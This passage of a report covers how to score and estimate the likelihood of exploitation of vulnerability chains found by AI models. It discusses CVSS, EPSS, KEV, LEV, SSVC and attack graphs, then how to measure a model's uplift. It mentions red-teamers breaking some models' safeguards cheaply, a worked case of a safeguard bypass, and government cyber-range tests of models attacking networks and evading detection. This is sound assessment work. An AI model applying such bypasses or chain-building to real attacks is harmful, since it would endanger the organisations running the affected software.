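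The chain scores no higher than the login bypass alone. The bypass works over the network with no privileges and no user interaction, and its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is already High. An attacker who goes from administrator to root gains more control, but CVSS has no impact value above High to record it.

The root flaw's own score gave little sign of its role in the attack. Palo Alto Networks labelled it "Severity: MEDIUM, Suggested Urgency: HIGHEST" in *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS*. Urgency is one of CVSS 4.0's supplemental metrics, which don't affect the score. A program that sorted flaws by score would therefore have put this one well down the list, though someone who read the advisory would have understood the danger.

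The low score probably did little harm on firewalls that had both flaws, because the same updates fixed both. But PAN-OS 10.1 had the root flaw without the login bypass, so its owners saw only a Medium rating, even though an attacker with a stolen administrator's password could have used the flaw.

The root flaw's two scores also reflect a disagreement about its impact. The version 3.1 vector in OSV's *CVE-2024-9474* (2024), an entry in an open vulnerability database, has High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The version 4.0 vector in CIRCL's *CVE-2024-9474* (2024) has High impact on integrity and none on the other two. Using the narrower impacts in the version 3.1 formula lowers the score from 7.2 to 4.9. The narrower view is defensible for the flaw alone, since CVSS counts only what the attacker gains and an administrator already has wide powers over a firewall. In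 the chain, however, the attacker starts with no access. An assessor should therefore judge a chain's impact from the attacker's starting position instead of copying the last flaw's impact.

Local conditions can matter more than any of this. Palo Alto Networks lowers the score of the login bypass, the first flaw in the chain, from 9.3 to 5.9 (Medium) for customers who let only a single, tightly controlled machine reach the management page.

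### Chains that the method handles badly

Some links have no CVE and no score, such as the role with more permissions than it needed in the cloud attack that Stephens described. An analyst can list such a link as a precondition, but this doesn't change the score, because FIRST tells assessors to assume that any configuration the attack requires is present. The score is therefore right for customers whose role has the excess permissions and much too high for everyone else. The assessor should state the condition beside the score and estimate how common it is.

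Other links score too low to prompt action. Several of Mythos Preview's Linux chains needed a flaw that reveals where the kernel keeps its data. A local flaw that only leaks a little information scores 3.3 in version 3.1. FIRST notes that the payment card industry adopted CVSS in 2007 and requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A merchant could therefore leave the leak in place and still comply. The complete Linux chain, which gives an ordinary user full control, scores 7.8 if its attack complexity is low, the same as flaw A, a single flaw with the same result. That score is rated High rather than Critical, which seems fair for an attack that requires an account on the machine.

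Long chains are often unreliable. If each of four links works half the time and the attempts are independent, the chain works about 6% of the time. CVSS barely reflects this. Attack Complexity excludes the number of attempts, and version 4.0's Attack Requirements metric has only two values, so a chain with four unreliable steps gets the same value as a chain with one. FIRST's method can also drop a difficulty that the metrics do cover. If the first flaw is easy to exploit over the network and a later one requires the attacker to defeat a built-in defence, the method uses the first flaw's low complexity and gives 9.8, whereas carrying the high complexity forward gives 8.1. A report should therefore give the recorded success rate beside the score.

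When a chain crosses products, the assessor has to decide whether its scope changes, and FIRST's worked example covers only flaws that leave the scope unchanged. Mythos Preview's browser chain started with a web page and ended with the attacker writing to the visitor's operating system kernel. Assuming low attack complexity and full control at the end, the chain scores 9.6 if the assessor treats the whole attack as crossing a security boundary, or 8.8 if they take the scope from a final flaw that lies wholly within the operating system. The higher score fits FIRST's definitions better, since escaping a sandbox counts as a change of scope. Version 4.0 replaces Scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and subsequent systems. This helps with a single flaw, but a chain can have several vulnerable systems, and the assessor still has to decide which one to rate as the vulnerable system.

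It is also unclear who should score a chain that involves several companies. The maker of a product, or someone acting for it, normally assigns the base score. A browser company and an operating system company would each score their own flaw, but neither has to score the combination. FIRST makes "the analyst" responsible for the chain, which in practice means whoever chooses to publish it. If the analyst is the AI developer whose model found the chain, or an authority that wants to restrict the model, others have reason to check the vector closely.

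The scale also stops at 10, so a chain that includes a flaw scoring 9.8 can score at most 0.2 points higher than that flaw. More importantly, the score does not reflect the number of systems at risk. A chain that takes over an obscure program with 50 users can score 10, and so can one that takes over firewalls at thousands of banks. FIRST lists the number of affected customers, financial losses and threats to life among the factors that organisations must weigh outside CVSS. Version 4.0 lets assessors record whether attackers can automate an attack across many targets and how much they gain from each success. These supplemental metrics do not change the score, but they are worth reporting to anyone making a policy decision.

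### How far scorers agree

Mell and colleagues tested whether the version 3 formula reflects the judgement of the people who maintain CVSS. They chose 66 vectors that cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. Twelve experts from the CVSS working group compared the vectors two at a time, choosing the more severe one and indicating whether it was much more severe. The researchers merged the twelve rankings by vote, then calculated the scores closest to the formula's that agreed with the merged ranking. The formula's scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. When the researchers repeated the calculation leaving out one expert at a time, the average difference stayed at 0.13 and the maximum averaged 0.52.

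These errors are small, and the study is good evidence that the formula does what its designers wanted. But it didn't test whether two assessors would choose the same vector for the same flaw, because the researchers gave the experts finished vectors to compare. Choosing the vector is the hard part of scoring a chain. If an assessor starting from a 9.8 vector decides that the attack needs a user's help, the score drops by 1.0 point. If the assessor decides instead that the attack's complexity is high, it drops by 1.7. Either drop is at least seven times the formula's average error.

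Ratings of a single flaw can differ widely, as they did between Anthropic's model and the maintainers who rated the same findings. Even FIRST's version 4.0 guide contains a mistake. It describes the leaked administrator's password as a loss of confidentiality only, but the vector printed beneath that description records a loss of availability instead. Readers can spot the mistake because the guide includes the vector. For a disputed chain, two people should choose vectors independently and publish both, so that outsiders can see which metric they disagree about.

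Fewer single flaws now receive a second severity score. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to assign its own score to every submitted CVE, even when the organisation that issued the CVE had already scored it. It stopped doing this routinely in April 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), the agency now concentrates on flaws that CISA lists as exploited, flaws that affect federal systems, and flaws in software the government has designated as critical. Other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST may mark them "Not Scheduled". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agency was also moving its backlog from before 1 March into that category, except for flaws on CISA's list.

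The reason was the volume of CVEs. The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026) reported that NIST had processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher again.

The change causes particular problems for chains, because a minor flaw in ordinary software may not qualify for a NIST score until attackers have used it. Such a link may have only a score from the software's maker, or none. An assessor can email NIST to request a score for a particular CVE, and it is worth doing this for each link in a chain that might lead to official action. NIST reviews these requests as its resources allow. It cannot score the chain itself this way, because a chain has no CVE of its own.

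### The defence of CVSS

FIRST never claimed that the CVSS base score measured risk, which is a fair answer to the common complaint that CVSS scores are poor guides to which flaws attackers will use. In the version 3.1 guide, FIRST was already responding to concerns that people were using the base score where they needed a full risk assessment. In version 4.0, it added labels to make a score's limits visible. CVSS-B means the score uses only the base metrics, and CVSS-BTE means it also uses information about threats and the local environment. FIRST regards a thorough CVSS-BTE score as much closer to a measure of risk.

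The threat information in version 4.0 can only lower a score. Attackers were exploiting the login bypass, but Palo Alto Networks scored it 9.3 both with threat information and without it (CVSS-B), because the base score already assumes exploitation. If a model finds a chain and the model's developer keeps it secret, there may be no public exploit code or reported attack. An assessor would then normally choose "Unreported", which lowers the score. But FIRST also counts a flaw as "Attacked" if tools that simplify exploitation, such as exploit toolkits, are available publicly or privately. It is debatable whether a model that can write the exploit on request is such a tool, so the assessor should explain the choice.

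FIRST's answer does not address the problems that chains cause, because those problems concern severity, which CVSS does claim to measure. The metric-by-metric reading leaves out a step the attack needs, and a browser chain can score above or below 9.0 depending on its scope. If an authority restricted any model that produced a chain scoring 9.0 or more, whether it restricted a model that found the chain in FIRST's own guide would depend on how the assessor read one sentence of advice.

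## Estimating how likely the chain is to be exploited

A chain's CVSS score doesn't measure how likely attackers are to use it. Security teams have four public tools for judging that. EPSS forecasts exploitation, KEV lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, LEV estimates which exploited flaws such lists have missed, and SSVC turns the evidence into a recommended action. All four assess one CVE at a time, so an assessor has to combine their results for a chain, which they weren't designed for. If the finder has kept the chain secret, the tools may not have any results for it.

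### EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published CVE a probability, updated daily, that attackers will try to exploit it somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores, and a company called Empirical Security trains the model. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), by EPSS creators Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, describes the first model as simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. That model used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a few facts into a probability, to forecast exploitation in the first year after a flaw was published.

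The current model is much larger. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it takes about 1,400 inputs and uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski et al., 2025) lists some of the inputs, including the product's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions of it online and public exploit code. A few security monitoring companies supply the training data from sensors on their customers' networks. Outsiders can compare the forecasts with later events, but they can't trace why a particular flaw got its score because FIRST doesn't share the data or the code.

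EPSS counts attempts at exploitation, whether or not they succeed. It also leaves past exploitation out of its inputs, because including it made the model worse at predicting new exploitation, as *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains. A flaw's score therefore doesn't rise just because attackers used the flaw last month, and FIRST advises people to trust evidence of exploitation over the score whenever they have it. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to test exploits, also objects that EPSS treats the existence of exploit code as a major signal even though nobody checks that the code works. That could become a bigger problem if people use AI models to publish large amounts of plausible code that fails.

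EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of both versions on the same data, using a measure on which a random ranking scores about 0.025 and a perfect one scores 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, which is 23% higher. The company trains the model and sells support for it, so an outside test would be more persuasive.

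The new version also changed individual scores abruptly. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a record of one flaw's scores, shows the probability rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 began. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5913* shows another flaw rising from 0.07% to 0.21% on the same day. The change of model is a much more likely cause than a sudden change in attackers' behavior. An assessor who cites a rising EPSS score should check that the period of the rise doesn't include 15 June.

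The best independent test of EPSS covers version 4. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, took 38,368 CVEs published between March and December 2025 and reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores each had 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days. Of the 40 flaws CISA added, the EPSS selection contained 16 and the CVSS selection contained 5. Many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, so the CVSS count depended partly on how the researchers broke the ties, but it could not have been higher than 9.

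For flaws published in the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4. A different tie-break could have reversed that order, and 11 cases are too few to show that EPSS got worse. More worryingly, in both periods, over half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection. The test also excluded flaws that CISA had listed by the 30th day, because there was nothing left to predict. This removed 92 flaws from the 2025 group and left 40.

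Links in the middle of a chain are especially likely to get low scores. The blog post *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-21590, a flaw in Juniper's networking equipment. It is on the KEV list, yet EPSS put its chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at only 1.7%. Attackers need local access to exploit it, and they have used it in a few targeted attacks, which sensors spread across the internet rarely detect. The account flaw on the invented document server is the same kind of flaw.

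### KEV

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. To be listed, a flaw must also have a CVE, be relevant to US government systems or critical infrastructure, and have a fix or workaround. Mell and Spring counted 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVEs. 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides* reports 1,812 entries two years later, 64% of them with CVSS scores below 9.0.

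Security companies keep wider lists. VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. Poireault reports that the median time between a CVE's publication and its entry on that list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Of the new entries, 23% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published. EPSS could not have warned of these in advance, because it only scores flaws that have a published CVE.

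An entry in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog shows that attackers can use one link, but not that they use it in this chain. For example, CISA listed the two Palo Alto firewall flaws separately. Absence from the catalog is even weaker evidence, because a chain that a model found last week, with no CVEs and no patches, can't qualify even if someone is already using it.

### LEV

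In May 2025, NIST published Mell and Spring's proposal for a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities. It estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw, using the flaw's past EPSS scores. The calculation divides the time since the flaw's first score into 30-day windows and takes the score from the first day of each:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ × d/30)

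Here p₁ to pₙ are the EPSS scores and d is the number of days in the last window, which may be incomplete. Suppose a flaw scored 0.05 in its first window, 0.10 in its second and 0.16 in its third, which is only 15 days old. The chance that nobody exploited it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 0.79, so its LEV is 0.21.

A flaw whose EPSS score stays low can still reach a high LEV over a long period. Mell and Spring calculate LEV for CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, over 20 windows. Its EPSS score was usually around 0.05 and never rose above 0.16, but its LEV reached 0.70. They suggest that maintainers of KEV lists investigate flaws with a high LEV, and that security teams use the highest of a flaw's EPSS score, LEV and KEV status (counted as 1 if listed).

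Mell and Spring call LEV a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. Lee seems right to doubt this in *LEV*, an article for the security company Greenbone. The formula requires the chance of exploitation in each window given that none has happened yet, so it doesn't matter that scores are too low for flaws that have already been exploited.

LEV can also be much too high. Suppose 100 flaws each have an EPSS score of 0.05 for 20 windows, and attackers exploit five of them in each window. If they choose five at random each time, they will have exploited about 64 of the flaws by the end, which matches each flaw's LEV of 0.64. If they keep using the same five, the other 95 are never exploited, but every flaw still has a LEV of 0.64. The EPSS scores are equally accurate in both cases. Mell and Spring say that wrongly assuming independence is one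 possible source of error, and that the margin of error is unknown because they lacked the exploitation data to measure it.

LEV is of little use for a new chain. A flaw that received its first EPSS score yesterday has almost no scoring history, so its LEV is close to zero no matter how dangerous it is.

### SSVC

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization in 2019. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action. CISA (2022) published its own version, which asks about:

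- exploitation status, meaning whether there is no known exploit, a proof of concept, or active use by attackers
- technical impact, meaning whether the attacker gains partial or total control
- whether attackers can automate exploitation
- how much essential services depend on the affected product
- how far an attack would harm public well-being

The tree's four outcomes run from Track through Track* and Attend to Act. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that maintains SSVC, counts a flaw as automatable if attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* combines whether a flaw is automatable with the value of each compromised system to estimate how much attackers would gain for their effort.

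SSVC is the easiest of the four to apply to a chain, because an analyst can answer its questions about the whole attack. One question is whether exploitation can be automated. On the invented server, a stranger can't reach the account flaw, so an automated attack on that flaw alone would stop at the first step. But a script that exploited the upload flaw first could then exploit the account flaw. CISA discusses chaining under this question in its guide to the decision tree, but the answers it publishes are for single CVEs, so someone has to work out the chain's answers by hand.

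Classifying flaws by hand takes time, and *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) identifies this as the reason SSVC is hard to use on thousands of them. The *FORGE* paper cites a study in which language models given the job consistently overestimated the danger. CERT/CC also requires credible public reporting before an analyst can call exploitation active, so an attack that nobody has reported doesn't count.

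US agencies now have to use a similar method. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order dated 10 June, sets each patch's deadline according to whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives them partial or total control. Automox, which sells patching software, notes that the order no longer requires agencies to use CVSS. Agencies must still judge each CVE separately.

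### Combining the links

Suppose the upload flaw has an EPSS score of 0.05 and the account flaw has one of 0.02. If the two events were independent, the chance that attackers would exploit both in the next 30 days would be 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, but there is seldom a good reason to believe that figure.

EPSS scores alone show only that the probability of both flaws being exploited is between 0 and 0.02. It can't exceed 0.02, because attackers can't exploit both flaws more often than they exploit the account flaw. It could be 0 if the attackers who use one never use the other. It rises with the correlation between the two events. If everyone who exploits the account flaw gets in through the upload flaw, the probability is 0.02, which is 20 times the figure that assumes independence.

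The joint probability is only an upper bound on the probability that the chain is exploited, because the chain requires the same attacker to use both flaws on the same victim. EPSS covers the whole internet, so both forecasts could come true without anyone using the chain if one group exploited the upload flaw in Brazil and another exploited the account flaw in Japan.

Publishing the chain gives attackers a reason to use the flaws together, so exploitation of one becomes strongly dependent on exploitation of the other. The individual scores may also rise, since EPSS takes exploit code and online discussion as inputs. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, whose score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days. If publication raised the scores for the invented server's flaws to 0.30 and 0.25, assuming independence would give a probability of 0.075, and the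 upper limit would rise from 0.02 to 0.25. An estimate for a chain should therefore be dated and record what was public at the time.

A decision about a model may also need a longer horizon than 30 days. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, extend an EPSS score p to a year with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). A 30-day score of 0.02 becomes a one-year probability of 22%. The formula assumes the score stays constant all year, which they call naive. It also has the same weakness as LEV, because attackers who ignored a flaw one month are likely to ignore it the next.

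### Reliability and repeated attempts

EPSS counts attempts, so an assessor also needs to measure how often an attempt succeeds by running the chain in tests. If a chain has five steps and each independently works 80% of the time, the whole chain works 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

An attacker who can try again has much better odds. In ten independent runs, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The table shows how much this chance depends on the circumstances.

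| What the attacker can do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Run the five-step chain once | 33% |
| Run it up to ten times, each run independent | 98% |
| Try each step up to three times without starting again | 96% |
| Run it up to ten times, but each failure has a 20% chance of alerting defenders, who end the attack | 71% |
| Run it ten times on one machine, when the chain always works on a third of machines and never on the rest | 33% |

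Automation matters because it makes retries almost effortless. A script can keep repeating a chain that fails two times in three, even when a person might give up. An attacker can also install the same software on their own machine and have an AI model improve the exploit there. Failures on that machine alert nobody, so the attacker risks detection only when running the exploit against the victim.

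Runs aren't independent when they fail for a common reason. The victim may have installed a patch or turned off a feature that the chain needs. The first run may crash the service, or a firewall may start blocking the attacker's address. In the last row of the table, ten tries on one machine are no more likely to succeed than one, though an attacker who tried ten different machines would still have a 98% chance of breaking into at least one.

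Retrying helps a model write an exploit when its attempts fail by chance, but not when the same defence blocks every attempt. The second happened when Mythos Preview ran several thousand scans for a remote Linux exploit without producing one. If each scan had had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 scans would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one exploit.

To tell these cases apart, a tester can run the chain several times on each of several differently configured machines, restoring each machine to its original state between runs. If the successes cluster on certain machines, the assessor should report the share of machines on which the chain works. An average over all runs would hide the pattern, and putting that average into the retry formula would give too high an answer.

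### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a map of the routes an attacker could take through a particular network. In one common form, each node is something the attacker has gained, such as an account on a server, and each arrow is a step from one node to another. A step has preconditions, which the attacker must already meet, and postconditions, which are what the attacker gains. Anoop Singhal and Xinming Ou described a version with probabilities in a 2011 report for NIST, *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*.

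Suppose a stranger attacking the invented server has two ways to get into the limited account. The upload flaw works with probability 0.6 and a stolen password works with probability 0.5. From there, the account flaw gives full control with probability 0.5. If the three steps succeed independently, both ways in fail with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The attacker therefore gets into the limited account with probability 0.8 and takes full control with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

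The order of the calculation matters because both routes use the same account flaw. The first route has a total probability of 0.3 and the second has 0.25. Treating them as independent attacks would give 1 − 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.475, which is too high because both routes fail if the attacker can't exploit that flaw. In a large network, where many routes share many steps, exact calculation becomes slow and software often has to approximate.

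The graph also shows which repair helps most, which a list sorted by CVSS or EPSS score would not. Fixing the upload flaw lowers the chance of full control from 0.4 to 0.25. Fixing the account flaw lowers it to 0, though the stranger can still get into the limited account.

To build a graph, an organisation needs to know what software runs on each machine, which machines can connect to each other, who has which accounts, and how likely each step is to work. Few organisations have all this information, and the records go out of date whenever someone changes a setting. The graph also omits flaws that nobody has found. At the rate AI models found flaws in 2026, a graph could be missing an important route within days.

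The step probabilities are the weakest part of the estimate. Singhal and Ou took theirs from CVSS metrics, which FIRST did not design as probabilities. Hellsten and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring system matters by putting four systems into a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. Scores from CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin, differed enough to change which flaws a defender might fix first. EPSS scores were very low for the kind of equipment substations use, which criminals seldom attack because there is little money in it, but a state preparing for sabotage would have different motives. Three of the six researchers work for Lockheed Martin, so readers should be cautious about comparisons that favour IronMiner. The differences among the public systems, however, match earlier work by Koscinski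 and colleagues, who compared four systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found only five flaws in the top 100 of all four.

Attack graphs suit a company deciding what to repair. An authority judging an AI model has a harder problem, because the chain may threaten thousands of networks with different layouts. The authority could build graphs for a few typical networks, such as those of a hospital and a small bank, and report the range of likelihoods.

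### Proposals for scoring chains

Several proposals in 2026 tried to fill these gaps. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) summarises a policy paper the security company presented at a White House consultation in June. Rapid7 argues that KEV is backward-looking by design, that EPSS reflects the habits of past attackers, and that severity scores miss chains of minor flaws. It proposes that the public systems give weight to verified AI demonstrations that a flaw is exploitable, that vulnerability records include data on chaining, and that AI findings come with guidance on whether attackers can reach the flaw.

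Recognising AI demonstrations would help most with flaws that are too new to appear in KEV. A working exploit is better evidence than the mere existence of code, if someone other than the model's developer has checked it. *FORGE* records how far its agents get in exploiting each flaw and suggests comparing those results with EPSS and CVSS scores. But a demonstration proves only that exploitation is possible, and most exploitable flaws never attract an attacker. If EPSS took in thousands of AI demonstrations without evidence that attackers follow them up, its probabilities could become too high.

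Chaining data would be useful but hard to maintain. The 100,000 or so CVEs published in 2026 by mid-November make about five billion possible pairs, too many for anyone to review. It would be more practical to record what each flaw requires and provides, so that software could search for matches. The account flaw's entry would read "requires a limited account, provides administrator access". Attackers could run the same search, although anyone with a capable model can already work out much of this from the published descriptions.

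Guidance on reachability is the most modest of the three proposals and probably the easiest to adopt, because a finder who has run the chain already knows which settings it needs. Listing those settings would let each organisation check its own systems, and would have spared maintainers some of the reports about code that attackers can't normally reach.

Truong (2026) goes further and makes the attack graph the basic unit of assessment. Truong proposes adding ratings for "chainability" and AI exploitability to CVSS, then scoring whole paths through the graph. Path scores measure the right thing, but a chainability rating for a single flaw is less convincing because chainability depends on what else is installed. The account flaw, for example, would deserve a high rating on a server that also has the upload flaw and a lower one on a server that attackers can't get into.

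Hellsten and colleagues suggest blending existing scoring systems, either as a weighted average or by starting from CVSS and adjusting for threat. A blended score is convenient for sorting a queue, but it hides too much for a policy decision, since a severe chain that nobody will use could get the same score as a minor flaw under constant attack.

### Whether EPSS is outdated

In April 2026, Anthropic advised defenders to patch everything in KEV first and then every flaw above a chosen EPSS score. CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026) collected reactions. Ramy Houssaini of Cloudflare called both CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated" and argued that organisations should move to real-time defence because AI had cut the time to exploitation to minutes. Michael Roytman, a co-founder of Empirical Security and an original EPSS author, defended EPSS as a forecast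 that lets people act selectively.

Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, and its *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* also promotes the company's paid models, which account for a customer's own systems. Cloudflare sells real-time defence, and Rapid7 sells software for deciding which exposures to fix. Cisco Talos recommends using EPSS and other sources of exploitation data in addition to CVSS, and Roytman names Cisco among the companies that have built EPSS into their products.

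Houssaini is wrong that EPSS relies on 30 days of historical data, since 30 days is the period it forecasts. The point about speed is stronger, because a daily score can't help with an attack that begins an hour after disclosure. According to VulnCheck, nearly a quarter of newly listed flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published. That share was down from 29% in 2025, so AI had not yet made the problem worse by this measure. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication also held steady at about 200 in the half-year, while the number of CVEs grew quickly.

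CrowdSec, which sells live data on attacks, rates the 2021 Log4Shell flaw at only 3 out of 10 because it thinks most of those still scanning for the flaw are researchers and testers (*How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS*, 2026). EPSS gave the same flaw a score above 0.99 in September, according to 蔡小靚. Both scores can be right, because EPSS forecasts exploitation attempts and a harmless scan can look like one.

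There is also evidence that KEV is the better guide for the flaws it lists. Security Boulevard (2025) reports an analysis in which the researcher Parla found EPSS mostly less effective than using KEV directly. This fits Anthropic's advice to start with KEV and FIRST's advice to put evidence of exploitation ahead of the EPSS forecast. For the hundreds of thousands of published flaws that aren't in KEV, EPSS is the best free starting point. It clearly beat CVSS in the larger of Martinuz and Ceravolo's two tests, and nobody in the dispute has published a better result for a rival.

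That defence doesn't apply to unpublished chains. One security chief told CSO Online that EPSS would be extremely useful for identifying flaws without CVEs, but EPSS doesn't score such flaws. Roytman says in the same article that scoring them would require new models built for each organisation's systems.

### Chains that nobody has published

If a chain has no CVE or EPSS score, an assessor might start from how often attackers have exploited similar flaws. VulnCheck's July count was 14 exploited out of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. These were single flaws, though, and some had been public for only a short time. A tested chain that gives full control of a widely used product would interest attackers far more than a typical flaw in that count.

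It is better to estimate the likelihood of exploitation in parts. For a secret chain, someone else has to find or steal it before most users have patched, choose to use it, and then succeed. If an assessor puts these at 10%, 50% and 98%, each given the one before, the chance of a successful attack is about 5%. The report should label the first two figures as guesses and the third as a test result.

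The estimate needs redoing when a patch comes out, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Attackers began exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw, for example, within four days of its disclosure. The 10% estimate also holds only if outsiders have to find the chain without much help. If they can use the model that found it, or another nearly as capable, the figure could be several times higher.

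## Measuring what the model adds and rating a safeguard bypass

A chain's severity and likelihood describe what could happen to the people who run the affected software. An authority considering restricting an AI model also needs to know how much harder the attack would be without that model. Security researchers call this difference capability gain, or uplift. An assessor measures it by giving the same task to whatever else an attacker could use. If safeguards normally stop the model from helping, the assessor must also judge how serious the bypass is. Anthropic and a Washington think tank each proposed a way to do that in the summer of 2026.

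### Comparing the model with the alternatives

An attacker's alternatives include older models, rival models, ordinary tools such as vulnerability scanners, and human experts. The table gives invented results for the chain on the document server, with ten attempts for each option.

| Option | Successes in ten attempts | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, safeguards off | 8 | $40 | $50 |
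| New model, safeguards on, with a bypass | 3 | $60 | $200 |
| New model, safeguards on, no bypass | 0 | $5 | No successes |
| The developer's previous model, safeguards off | 1 | $40 | $400 |
| Best open-weight model | 1 | $10 | $100 |
| Vulnerability scanner | 0 | $1 | No successes |
| Human expert | 9 | $5,000 | About $5,600 |

The new model succeeds eight times as often as its predecessor, but the public can use it only with its safeguards on. Someone with the bypass pays $200 per success, twice what they would pay using the open-weight model. On these figures, the bypass would help an attacker who was in a hurry but not one who wanted to save money.

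Ten attempts are too few to be conclusive, though, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The open-weight model's cost per success could therefore be between $22 and $4,000.

Every option also needs the same starting information. If the new model searched a whole program for the flaw and the tester shows a weaker model only the faulty function, the weaker model skips most of the work of finding it. The tester should log human help for each option, because an expert who helps one model and not another makes the comparison unfair.

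Spending limits also affect test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit, so a failed attempt may show only that the tester stopped paying for more tokens. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in ordinary IT systems on the way to that equipment. AISI was careful not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

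Tasks that are too easy hide the differences between models. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same set of short challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 100% and 94% respectively in simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% in evading detection. The gap was much wider on AISI's hardest range, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

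### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

The baseline is the set of alternatives that an assessor compares the model with, and the choice of baseline can decide a case. For example, in the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that several weaker models could reproduce the reported demonstrations, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner.

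Open-weight models make a good minimum baseline because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. In 2026, AISI gave open-weight and leading closed models the same cyber tasks, and The Decoder reported that the open-weight models matched what the best closed models had achieved about four months earlier. The lag was about seven months on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

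A model's price can matter as much as its capability. The Decoder puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, so an assessor needs to know both the price and the success rate.

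A rival closed model belongs in the baseline only if attackers can get it to help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured what it would cost to make each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor could reasonably count Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as available to attackers. Counting the other two without a known bypass would be a mistake, because each developer could then excuse its own model by pointing to the other's.

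Testing weaker models after a chain has been published can make the baseline look stronger than it was when the new model found the chain, because a weaker model may copy the write-up from its training data or the internet. The assessor should use versions of the weaker models from before publication, without internet access, or set a fresh task of similar difficulty.

A model can make attacks more damaging without giving attackers new capabilities. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used known weaknesses, and their AI agents relied on tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks did more damage because they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. An assessor who looked only for new capabilities would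 find none and miss the reason for the rise. Assessors should therefore report cost and time per success alongside the success rate.

### The December 2026 test on a hardened network

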